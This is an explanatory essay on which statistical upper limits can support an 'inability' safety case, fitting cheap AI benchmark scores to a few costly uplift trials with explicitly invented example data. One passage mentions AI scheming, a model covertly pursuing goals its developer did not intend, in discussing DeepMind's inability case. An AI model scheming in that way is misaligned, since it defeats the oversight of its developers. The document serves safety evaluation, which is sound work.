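# Which statistical bound can show that an AI model falls below a harm threshold

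## The inability claim, the anchor studies and the fitted relation

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as producing a virus or breaking into a power company's network. The most realistic tests put people in a laboratory for weeks, some with the AI model and some without, and very few models are tested this way. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model, but a score on a set of questions does not measure harm. Developers and outside evaluators would therefore like to fit a relation between the automated scores and the few laboratory results, and use it to argue that a new model with a low enough score stays below the danger level. A relation fitted to so few results is uncertain, and statisticians have several ways of putting an upper limit on its predictions. These limits have different meanings and can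 differ widely.

The conclusion of such an argument is an inability claim, which states that a model lacks the capability to reach a harm threshold. A harm threshold is the level at which the model would count as too dangerous without further safeguards. The claim is about what the model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it had the motive and nothing else stood in its way. Evidence can be direct, from a test of the action itself, or indirect, from a test showing that the model lacks a skill the action requires.

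### The claim's place in a safety case

An inability claim is usually part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because the system counts as unsafe until the arguments are convincing. The developer has to show that the model falls below the company's own capability threshold and also explain why models below that threshold are safe to release.

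Instead of claiming inability, a developer can argue that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (a control argument), or that the model would behave well even though it has the dangerous capability (a trustworthiness argument). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, chose inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood of these arguments. Their paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, uses cyberattacks as its example and sets out each step between the claim "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" and a test result.

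The argument begins with risk models, each made up of a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, the AI system raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder.

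The next step is to choose proxy tasks, concrete exercises on which performance should correlate with the dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so a computer can grade the result. Each set of challenges is then given score thresholds that correspond to the abilities of different threat actors. Finally, the developer runs the tests, taking care to draw out the model's full ability, and reports that the system did not score above the apprentice's baseline on the vulnerability-discovery tasks.

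In this chain, the developer replaces a claim about danger with a claim about a test. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution and set two conditions for it. Performance on the tasks must strongly indicate how much help a real attacker would get. The thresholds must also separate scores that indicate practical benefit from scores that don't. Setting them requires knowing how real non-experts and apprentices perform on the same tasks with only internet search. The best evidence for both conditions comes from experiments with people, and Goemans and colleagues concede that an inability case loses credibility without reliable data from such experiments.

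They also declined to put a number on the acceptable risk. They wrote that tying test scores to a quantitative risk threshold would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet deliver. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute's own summary of the work, warns that confidence in the inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. The institute didn't say by how much. A statistical upper limit can supply that number, at least for the part of the doubt that comes from having few studies.

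### Why a low score is not yet a low risk

Developers rely heavily on tests that are cheap to run. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded question sets made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. It judged the question sets' implications for actual risk uncertain.

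A sound measurement of one skill can be poor evidence about a related one. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model's ability to spot errors that test-writers planted in published laboratory protocols. That skill overlaps with helping a person whose experiment has just failed, but the test didn't measure whether the model helped anyone. Results have also diverged in experiments with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI access were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer, while the largest trial in a physical laboratory found no significant difference in how many novices completed its core procedure.

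A low score may reflect the testing rather than the system's ability. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the founding document of an international group of biological evaluators, accepts low performance as evidence against a capability only when the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers drew out what the system could do.

The argument can also fail at the step from capability to harm. Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, aimed at scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that severe harm would require both top human-level stealth and the model's awareness of its own situation, and used proxy tasks to show that the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clarity of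 the case but finds the first premise unproven. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which required no stealth. If harm can happen without the capability that the proxy tasks measure, a low score on them rules out less than it seems to, and no statistical treatment of the scores can fix that.

Statistics can address the narrower link between an easily obtained score and an outcome measured in people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for this link. Before researchers extend findings from proxy tasks to dissimilar target tasks, the proxies should predict results on similar tasks not used in the fitting, with an R-squared above, for example, 0.25. R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. An R-squared of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained,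 so this standard can screen out useless proxies but can't by itself support a claim that a particular model is safe.

### Why there are so few anchors

An anchor study is an expensive, realistic study that measures the harm-relevant outcome for one AI model. The outcome is usually uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests improvement, and the measured effect may be zero or negative.

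According to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, developing a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically scored tasks) costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. An uplift study large enough to produce a clear result costs millions. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat such a study once a year, but not for every model or even every generation of models. At one study a year, six anchor studies would take six years, and by then hardly anyone would still use the model tested in the first.

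So far SecureBio counts only one laboratory trial as sufficiently large, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 77 of them with AI models and 76 with the internet alone, for a total of nearly 24,000 scheduled hours. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or ran for a short time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends prioritizing rich description of how people work with the AI system over statistical power. Such descriptions may explain more about the mechanism, but they don't produce a number precise enough to plot.

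Even the Active Site trial is hard to use as an anchor. Participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and switch between them, and two new models were added during the trial. The outcome therefore reflects a changing mixture of models, so no single score from a cheap test can be paired with it. Anchor studies for a fitted relation would have to restrict each group of participants to one model, which would make each anchor even more expensive.

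SecureBio proposes to address the shortage by looking for "correlates of uplift". The phrase copies a term from vaccine research, where correlates of protection are easily measured features of the immune response that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work. Evaluators would record in detail how participants used the AI model, then check whether it did well on benchmark questions about the points where it had helped them and badly where it had misled them. They would also check whether a model that gave more uplift than another had a correspondingly higher benchmark score. Where benchmark results match uplift, evaluators can use the benchmark as a cheap way to estimate uplift for every new model, including before release. SecureBio writes that a small number of good uplift studies "could plausibly anchor a much larger, much cheaper eval-based monitoring regime".

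Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at the detailed part of that work in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which appeared in November 2026. They used the Active Site transcripts and notebooks to re-examine one step of the cloning task that people could do entirely at a computer, choosing the right DNA pieces and the right method for joining them. The original analysis had credited 56 participants in the AI group with requesting the right pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 were using a combination and a method that could have worked by their last attempt. Twelve of the 29 succeeded. Bad advice may explain much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

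That is encouraging for the idea of correlates, because a cheap test can check this kind of advice. It also means the 2025 result can't simply be assumed to hold for newer models. The numerical relation between scores and uplift has not yet been established, and in August 2026 NTI listed studies of it among the possible priorities for its research agenda.

### Six invented anchors and a line

The statistical problem is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that evaluators have completed anchor studies for six models. The models, scores and results are all invented. The cheap score runs from 0 to 100, and the outcome is the rise in novices' success rate, in percentage points, when they have the model. Models A to F come with these figures:

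| Invented model | Cheap score | Outcome (points) | Value on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 2 | 1.86 | +0.14 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 3.91 | −0.91 |
| C | 40 | 7 | 5.97 | +1.03 |
| D | 50 | 7 | 8.03 | −1.03 |
| E | 60 | 12 | 10.09 | +1.91 |
| F | 70 | 11 | 12.14 | −1.14 |

The outcomes rise with the scores, though not smoothly. C and D have the same outcome despite a ten-point gap in score, and F did slightly less for novices than E. No straight line passes through all six points, so one has to choose the line that misses them by the least. The usual method is least squares. For any candidate line, take the vertical distance from each point to the line (the residual), square it, and add up the six squares. Squaring makes misses above and below the line count alike and makes large misses count most. The line −2 + 0.2 × score, with its round numbers, gives a total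 of 8.00. The best possible line gives 7.94:

outcome = −2.257 + 0.2057 × score

The least-squares line can be calculated directly. It always passes through the point of averages, here a score of 45 and an outcome of 7. To get the slope, we multiply each model's difference from the average score by its difference from the average outcome and add the products, which gives 360. We then divide by the sum of the squared differences from the average score, 1,750. The slope is 0.2057, so ten more points on the cheap test go with about two more percentage points of uplift. This line is the fitted relation, which estimates the expected outcome at each score on the cheap test.

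The size of a typical miss matters as much as the line. Dividing the total of 7.94 by 4 and taking the square root gives an estimate of 1.409 points, called the residual standard deviation, s. The divisor is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of models minus the two quantities estimated in fitting the line, its height and its slope (6 − 2 = 4). With only two anchors, the line would pass through both exactly and the misses would be zero, however erratic the models were.

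Four is too few to estimate the scatter precisely. If the misses are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 4.0 points, so the real scatter could be almost three times the estimate. Any bound that accounts for the small number of anchors has to include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty about the line.

The invented data also vary less than real data would, because each real trial result includes chance variation. With 75 people in each group and success rates near 10 percent, chance alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of about 5 points. Reducing that error to 1.4 points would take roughly 900 people in each group, before allowing for any real differences between models with the same score.

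The line fits the six models' outcomes closely, with an R-squared of 0.90. The outcomes have a total sum of squares of 82 around their mean, and the line leaves 7.94 of that unexplained. This R-squared tends to overstate how well the line would predict new models, because it is measured on the same points used to fit the line. Predicting each model from a line fitted to the other five gives an R-squared of about 0.78, which is still well above the 0.25 suggested in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*.

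The harm threshold in this example is 10 points, also an invented figure. A line fitted to the other five anchors predicts 9.3 points for model E, which is below the threshold, but E's measured outcome was 12. A developer who had those five studies and relied on the line's prediction alone would have wrongly declared E safe, even though most people would call the relation strong.

### Upper limits and the question they answer

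The line fitted to all six anchors reaches the 10-point threshold at a score of 59.6, so a new model with that score has an expected outcome equal to the threshold. If outcomes fall above and below the line equally often, about half of all models with that score would exceed the threshold. To support an inability claim, a developer needs an upper limit that the outcome stays below, with a stated error rate.

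There are three classical kinds of upper limit. A confidence limit bounds the average outcome of models with a given score on an inexpensive test. A prediction limit bounds the outcome of one new model with that score. A tolerance limit bounds, with stated confidence, the outcomes of a stated share of all models with that score. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh anchors, a 95 percent limit would correctly bound its target in 95 percent of the runs. Statisticians call this success rate coverage.

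For an inability claim, only the upper end of the interval matters. If a model helps novices less than the line predicts, the developer may have spent money on safeguards it didn't need, but a model that helps them much more could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio makes the same point about biological tests, where wrongly clearing a model is far worse than wrongly flagging one. A two-sided 95 percent interval splits its 5 percent error between the two ends, leaving 2.5 percent for outcomes above the top. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5 percent there, so it sits somewhat lower for the same stated confidence.

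At the usual confidence levels, each of these limits lies above the fitted line and so reaches 10 points at a lower score than the line does. The cut-off score is the highest score at which the limit is still below the harm threshold, and the safety margin is the distance from the cut-off score up to 59.6. The developer's choice of limit therefore determines how far below 59.6 a new model must score before anyone can justifiably claim that it falls short of the threshold.

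## Bounding the average relation: the case for confidence limits

A confidence limit allows for the fact that six different anchor studies would have produced a somewhat different line. At the same stated confidence it is the narrowest of the three classical limits, so it gives developers the highest cut-off score. The one-sided 95 percent limit on the average outcome at a cheap score x is

upper limit = fitted value + t × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

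Here n is the number of anchors, x̄ is their average score (45), and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences from that average (1,750). The residual standard deviation, s, is 1.409 points. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.132 for four degrees of freedom. If the scatter were known, the multiplier would be 1.645, so estimating it from six points puts the limit about 30 percent farther from the fitted line.

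The first term under the square root, 1/n, reflects uncertainty about the line's height. The second reflects uncertainty about its slope, which has no effect at the average score and a larger effect farther from it. At a score of 45, the fitted value is 7.0 and the limit is 8.2. At 59.6, the fitted value reaches the harm threshold of 10 points and the limit is 11.6.

The cut-off is the score at which the limit equals 10. At a score of 53, the fitted value is 8.65. The square root term is √(0.1667 + 0.0366) = 0.451, and multiplying it by 2.132 and 1.409 gives 1.35. Adding this to the fitted value gives 10.00, so the cut-off is 53.0 and the safety margin is 6.6 points on the cheap test.

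The cut-off would be too high only if the limit fell below 10 at the unknown score where the true line reaches the threshold. If evaluators repeated the exercise with new anchors, this would happen in only 5 percent of the repetitions. Because the limit rises steadily with the score, one cut-off also covers every lower score. This guarantee applies to the line, though, and whether it can support a claim about one model depends on why the anchors deviate from the line.

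### When a limit on the line is a limit on the model

Some of the scatter comes from chance in the trials, since some novices are more careful than others and some experiments fail by bad luck. If this sampling noise accounts for all of the scatter, every model's true outcome lies exactly on the true line, and models with the same proxy score give the same uplift. A confidence limit on the line then also bounds each model's true uplift, which is enough to support an inability claim.

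Under that assumption, a wider limit would be a mistake. The harm threshold applies to the model's actual effect on novices, but a limit on the result of one more trial would also have to allow for chance variation among that trial's participants. A developer using the wider limit would therefore lower its cut-off to allow for noise in a trial that nobody plans to run.

Model E shows how much depends on the assumption. A developer relying on the line from the other five anchors would have wrongly cleared E, but one using the confidence limit from those five, which is 10.7, would not have. E's measured outcome was 12, above even the limit, and the six points are consistent with two explanations. If E's trial had a standard error of 1.4 points, a true outcome of 10.7 could easily have produced a measurement of 12, and the limit may have been right. If the trial was very precise, E really is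 more dangerous than models with its score usually are, and the limit failed.

### Shelf lives and benchmark doses

Drug regulators have relied on this kind of limit for decades. To set a shelf life, a company stores several batches of a drug, measures them every few months, and fits a line to the measurements over time. FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) is the American edition of guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry. It recommends finding the earliest time at which the 95 percent confidence limit for the mean reaches the acceptance criterion. In one example, an impurity may not exceed 1.4 percent. With 12 months of data, the upper one-sided limit reaches 1.4 percent at 31 months, which supports the proposed shelf life of 24 months.

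The same calculation gave 53.0, with the cheap score in place of time and uplift in place of the impurity. The guidance also states that the *mean* value can be expected to stay within the criterion at 95 percent confidence.

Toxicologists do something similar when they set safe exposure levels. They give groups of animals different doses of a chemical, fit a curve, and find the benchmark dose, which produces a small, fixed change such as a 10 percent rise in the risk of a tumour. They then take the lower confidence limit on that dose, because the uncertainty is in the dose, on the horizontal axis, as it is with a cut-off score. This limit covers only uncertainty in the fitted curve, so regulators commonly divide it by ten for possible differences between animals and people, and by ten again for differences among people.

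In the shelf-life precedent, a company measures each batch repeatedly, so each batch has its own line, and the points scatter around it largely because of measurement error. Treating all scatter as noise is therefore reasonable for a single batch. Before fitting one line to several batches, the company has to test whether their slopes and starting values differ. FDA sets the significance level for these tests at 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05 to compensate for their low power with so few data. If the batches differ, the one with the shortest estimated shelf life determines the shelf life of all of them.

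An anchor study gives only one point per AI model, so evaluators can't fit a separate line for each model or run the same tests. A crude version of the worst-batch rule would draw a parallel line through E, the anchor furthest above the fitted line. That line reaches 10 points at a score of 50.3. But this method treats all of E's distance above the fitted line as real, and it has no known error rate.

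### What happens to individual batches

The same guidance says that a shelf life should hold for "all future batches" made and stored under similar conditions. Statisticians have long pointed out that a limit on the mean doesn't ensure this. In *Evaluating Current Practices in Shelf Life Estimation*, Capen, Christopher and colleagues (2017) tested the objection on potency measurements from 26 batches of one drug, most of them followed for 24 months. The researchers belonged to a working group of scientists from industry, government and universities, and an anonymous company supplied the data.

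They treated the 26 batches as the whole population and their fitted lines as the truth. The average line fell to the lower limit of 90 percent potency at 37.8 months, when 13 of the 26 batches were below it. They then took all 2,600 possible sets of three batches, calculated the shelf life that the ICH method would give for each set, and found the share of the 26 batches that would be below 90 percent when that shelf life ended. The average share was 10.6 percent, and the highest was 76.9 percent. The average rose to 20.6 percent in the 363 sets where the tests allowed one common line for all three batches, which is the case most like a single line through several AI models.

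With six batches instead of three, the overall failure rate fell to 6.5 percent, mainly because a larger set was more likely to include a fast-degrading batch, which shortened the shelf life for all batches. But where the tests still allowed one common line, 23.7 percent of batches failed.

Three arguments support the practice. First, protecting every batch would make companies throw away a great deal of good medicine. Capen and colleagues calculated that for all 26 batches to still meet the standard, the shelf life could be no longer than about 18 months. Second, they tried the usual alternative, which treats the batches as random draws from a larger population, and conceded that it did not manage the risk effectively either. Third, when a shelf life extends beyond the data, FDA expects the company to keep testing and confirm it.

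These reasons are good for a drug whose potency drifts slightly under 90 percent, but weaker for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen. One model above the threshold may matter more than the average of all the others, and a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

Drug regulators have begun to allow for differences between batches. ICH's April 2025 draft revision kept the confidence limit on the mean as a standard method. For five or more batches, it also allowed an analysis that treats batches as randomly varying and bounds the value for 95 percent of them. ICH advised the simpler analysis when there are only a few batches, for example three, or when the estimated variation between them is close to zero. Joachim Ermer, a specialist in pharmaceutical quality, noted that the newer approach gives broader limits than confidence intervals and wanted more discussion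 or worked examples (*The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*, 2025). The final guideline appeared on 26 November 2026 with several changes from the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*.

The draft's advice on small numbers of batches is hard to apply to AI models. With three batches, a company has too little data to estimate the random variation between them, so it uses the limit that ignores this variation, although the worst-batch rule gives some protection. An AI developer with few anchors also has too little data, but has no worst-batch rule. If it followed the advice, it would set a higher cut-off when it didn't know how much models differ than when it had good evidence that they differ a lot.

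### Separating trial noise from real differences

In principle, evaluators could check the assumption. If trial noise and real differences between models are independent, their variances add up:

residual variance = variance from trial noise + variance of real differences between models

The anchors give an estimate of the left-hand side, s² = 1.99. Each trial also gives an estimate of its own noise. When the outcome is a difference between two success rates, its standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. The average squared standard error gives the variance from trial noise, and subtracting it from s² leaves an estimate of the variance from real differences.

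With 900 people per group, as in the earlier calculation, the noise variance would be about 2.0, leaving nothing for real differences. A developer could then report that trial noise fully explains the scatter. With 2,000 people per group, the noise variance would be 0.9, leaving a variance of 1.09 for real differences, or a standard deviation of about 1.0 point.

Six anchors are too few to support either conclusion, because s² is a poor estimate of the residual variance. The 95 percent interval for the true residual standard deviation is 0.60 to 2.87 times s, which corresponds to variances from 0.71 to 16.4. Subtracting a noise variance of 2.0 from the upper limit leaves 14.4, so the real differences could have a standard deviation of 3.8 points even though the best estimate is zero. The larger trials hardly help, since with 2,000 people per group that standard deviation could still be anywhere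 from zero to 3.9 points.

A formal test would have the same trouble. Dividing the sum of squared residuals, 7.94, by the noise variance of 2.0 gives 3.97. If there were no real differences, this ratio would average 4 and would exceed 9.49 only 5 percent of the time, so the invented anchors pass easily. But if real differences were as large as the trial noise, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, the test would detect them in just 31 percent of such exercises. Using the drug regulators' significance level of 0.25 would raise the detection rate to 61 percent, but it would also produce a false alarm in a quarter of the cases where models don't differ.

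Detecting differences of that size 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would take about 27 anchors, or six anchors with roughly 4,300 people in each group. The Active Site trial had 153 participants altogether.

Some trial noise also does not show up in the residuals. If several studies compare their AI groups with the same internet-only group, an unusually weak internet-only group raises all of the measured outcomes together. The line moves up, but the points lie as close to it as before. Because the formula assumes independent errors, it gives a limit that is too narrow.

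A developer who uses the confidence limit for a single model therefore assumes that models with the same score do not really differ. In a safety case the developer bears the burden of proof, and failing to detect differences with six anchors is very weak evidence that there are none.

### Why more anchors make the problem worse

Collecting more anchor studies makes the fitted line more certain. As n grows, both terms under the square root shrink towards zero and the confidence limit approaches the line. This is appropriate if the models lie on the line, since developers who collect more evidence should get a smaller safety margin. But the margin shrinks even if the models don't lie on the line, because nothing in the formula keeps the limit away from it.

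Suppose that all of the scatter in the example is real, so that the outcomes of models with the same score have a standard deviation of 1.41 points around the line. Suppose also that the fitted line happens to be exactly right, and that additional anchors have the same spread of scores and the same scatter. The last column gives the share of models scoring exactly at the cut-off whose true outcome is above 10 points:

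| Anchors | Cut-off score | Safety margin | Models at the cut-off above the threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 53.0 | 6.6 | 17% |
| 60 | 57.7 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 600 | 59.0 | 0.6 | 47% |

With six anchors, uncertainty about the line happens to keep the cut-off low enough that five in six of these models are below the threshold. Adding anchors removes that protection. With 600, developers would know the average relation almost perfectly, but nearly half the models they cleared at the cut-off would be too dangerous. To keep the error rate for individual models fixed, the limit needs a term for the scatter of the models themselves, which a prediction limit adds under the square root.

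## Bounding the next model: the case for prediction limits

A new model's outcome can differ from the fitted line for two reasons. The line is slightly wrong because it is based on only six anchors, and the model will have its own deviation, as each anchor did. A prediction limit allows for both, whereas the confidence limit allows only for the error in the line.

If the new model's deviation is independent of the anchors, the two variances add up. Write σ for the true standard deviation of the scatter. The error in the line then has variance σ² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx), and the model's own deviation has variance σ². Adding them, putting the estimate s in place of σ and taking the square root gives

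upper limit = fitted value + t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

The prediction limit differs from the confidence limit only in the 1 added under the square root. That 1 is much larger than the other two terms, which sum to 0.167 at the average score. At a score of 45, the confidence limit was 8.2 points, but the prediction limit is 10.2, which is above the harm threshold.

The cut-off is therefore lower than the average anchor's score, at 43.8. The fitted value there is 6.75. The square root term is √(1 + 0.1667 + 0.0008) = 1.081, and multiplying it by 2.132 and 1.409 gives 3.25. Adding this to the fitted value gives 10.00. The safety margin is 15.8 points, compared with 6.6 for the confidence limit.

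If evaluators repeated the exercise with six fresh anchors and one new model each time, the new model's outcome would fall below the limit in 95 percent of the repetitions. This holds at every score if the true relation is a straight line and the deviations are independent, normally distributed and have the same spread at all scores. The assurance is stronger for models well below the cut-off. At a score of 30, even a 99 percent prediction limit stays under 10 points. At 53.0, the cut-off from the confidence limit, the prediction limit stays under 10 points only at levels up to 78 percent.

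More anchors reduce the terms for the error in the line, but not the 1. They give a better estimate of how widely models scatter, but they don't reveal where in that scatter the next model will fall. The table repeats the earlier calculation with prediction limits, again supposing that all the scatter is real and that the fitted line happens to be exactly right:

| Anchors | Cut-off score | Safety margin | Models at the cut-off above the threshold |
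|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 43.8 | 15.8 | 1% |
| 60 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5% |
| 600 | 48.3 | 11.3 | 5% |

The margin settles at 11.3 points and the share of dangerous models at the cut-off at 5 percent, instead of climbing towards half. With six anchors the share is only 1 percent because the table is calculated as if the line and the scatter were estimated correctly. The extra 4.5 points of margin allow for six anchors giving a line that is too low or a scatter that is too small.

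### A release decision concerns one model

A developer making an inability claim wants to release a particular model, and that model's uplift could be well above the average for all possible models with the same score. A low average therefore doesn't show that the model falls below the harm threshold. The average would matter to a government deciding whether models that score around 50 should, as a class, have to go through a laboratory trial.

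Checking against model E again, the other five anchors give a confidence limit of 10.7 and a prediction limit of 11.96. E's measured outcome was 12, which exceeds both limits, but the prediction limit by only 0.04. A 95 percent limit should fail one time in twenty, and E is the anchor furthest above the line, so one narrow miss there is not alarming.

Model D scored 50, so a developer using the confidence limit would clear it, but one using the prediction limit would not, even though D's measured outcome was 7 points, comfortably below the threshold. With a cut-off of 43.8, the developer would have to pay for a laboratory trial or add safeguards for D and for many other models that turn out to be harmless. Whether that burden is too great depends on how bad it would be to release a model like E by mistake.

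In return, a developer who uses the prediction limit doesn't have to claim that trial noise explains all the scatter, which six anchors can't establish.

### How cancer researchers find the threshold

Medical researchers have worked on a very similar problem for decades. The most important outcome in a cancer trial is usually how long patients live, which can take many years to measure. Researchers would like to rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival, such as the time until the cancer returns. To test whether a surrogate is reliable, they collect past trials that measured both and plot the treatment's effect on survival against its effect on the surrogate. Each trial is one point on the graph and corresponds to an anchor study. There are often fewer than ten trials.

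For a long time, the usual measure of a surrogate was the R-squared of this relation. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, recount two objections from the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues. The first is that nobody knows which R-squared below 1 is good enough. The second is that unless R-squared is exactly 1, some uncertainty about a new treatment's effect on survival remains even when researchers know its effect on the surrogate perfectly. The 1 under the square root represents this minimum uncertainty. A trial that measures survival directly has no such minimum, because its error shrinks towards zero as more patients join.

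Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure that takes the floor into account. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict that a treatment has some effect on survival. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each past trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on survival. Researchers usually express both as hazard ratios, which compare the rate of events in the treated group with the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.8 means a rate 20 percent lower. They then take logarithms, so that no effect becomes zero.
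2. Fit a line through these points.
3. Draw the prediction limits on either side of the line.
4. Find where the limit nearer to "no effect" crosses zero. The surrogate effect at that point is the threshold.

The cut-off score is derived in the same way, with the 10-point harm threshold in place of zero. A drug company wants to show that an effect exists, whereas an AI developer wants to show that one is small. In both cases, the burden of proof determines which side of the interval matters.

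A study of bladder cancer is close to the invented example in size and strength. Sternberg, Squifflet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer*, analysed nine trials of chemotherapy after surgery, with 1,075 patients. Six of the trials recorded separately when the cancer spread to distant parts of the body. Across those six, the relation between the effect on distant spread or death and the effect on survival had an R-squared of 0.90, the same as for models A to F:

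ln(hazard ratio for death) = 0.072 + 1.041 × ln(hazard ratio for distant spread or death)

This line reaches "no effect on survival" at a surrogate hazard ratio of 0.93. A company relying on the line alone could predict longer survival from a drug that cut the rate of distant spread or death by just more than 7 percent. The surrogate threshold effect was between 0.61 and 0.77, depending on the size of the future trial, which means a cut of 23 to 39 percent. All nine trials had also measured time to any recurrence or death. With that as the surrogate, the R-squared was 0.69, the line reached "no effect" at 0.92, and the threshold was between 0.46 and 0.66.

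Sternberg and colleagues also tested their predictions by leaving out each trial in turn and predicting its survival result from the others. Every result fell inside its 95 percent prediction interval. So did the result of a Spanish trial they had not used to fit the line, which predicted a hazard ratio for death of 0.53 (interval 0.34 to 0.83) where the trial had found 0.38. This is reassuring but not strong evidence of 95 percent coverage. If the intervals really covered only 80 percent of results, nine out of nine results would still fall inside them about 13 percent of the time.

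### Who uses prediction limits

According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, a study of breast cancer, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) first looks at the correlation between the effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome. It accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is above 0.85 and the underlying studies are reliable. If the upper limit is below 0.7, it draws no conclusion about validity. For surrogates between these cases, it proposes using the surrogate threshold effect. A mediocre surrogate can then still support a conclusion if the effect on it is large enough.

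The invented anchors would fall in this middle range. Their correlation is 0.95, but with six points its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.99. By IQWiG's standard, evaluators could not declare the cheap test a valid substitute for the laboratory trial. They would instead have to ask whether a given model's score was low enough, which leads to a cut-off.

English practice has been much looser. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2024), in *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment*, reviewed 47 cancer appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the health service should pay for. Eighteen used surrogates, with 37 surrogate relations in total. Randomised trials supported 11 of these relations, 12 relied on clinical opinion, and seven had no supporting evidence.

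Only two of the 37 included a prediction of the effect on the final outcome. One was a simple conversion for a breast cancer drug, in which five more months without progression would mean about 8.7 more months of life. It gave no limits around that estimate. The other was a surrogate threshold effect of 0.77 for a melanoma drug, which the drug met easily with a hazard ratio for recurrence of 0.57. Another appraisal cited a paper with a threshold of 0.88 but made no prediction. The method had been published more than fifteen years earlier, and statisticians had written guidance on it for NICE.

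AI evaluators cannot yet calculate such a threshold. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) calls the threshold a practical decision rule but notes that it has limited use with only one earlier study, because the calculation depends on how effects vary across studies. For AI models, the Active Site trial is the only large trial so far.

### The true outcome or the result of another trial

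The scatter s includes trial noise, so the prediction limit in the example bounds the result of another trial of the same size. Evaluators could instead try to bound the model's true outcome, since the harm depends on it.

Cancer researchers face the same choice. For bladder cancer, Sternberg and colleagues calculated the effect needed to predict a statistically significant survival benefit in a future trial. They gave a range of thresholds because a larger trial has less noise, which moves its threshold closer to the line. Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025), in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, instead predict the true effect in a new trial. They obtained a single threshold of 0.744 for four ovarian cancer trials.

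To bound the true outcome of a new AI model, evaluators would replace the model's full scatter with the part that reflects real differences between models:

upper limit = fitted value + t × √(variance of real differences + s² × (1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx))

If every anchor study had 2,000 people in each group, the estimated variance of real differences would be 1.09, as calculated earlier. With the same multiplier, which is only approximate here, the cut-off would be 47.2. If the estimated variance were zero, the formula would reduce to the confidence limit, which has a cut-off of 53.0. The cut-off can therefore range from 43.8 to 53.0, depending on a variance that is hard to estimate from six anchors.

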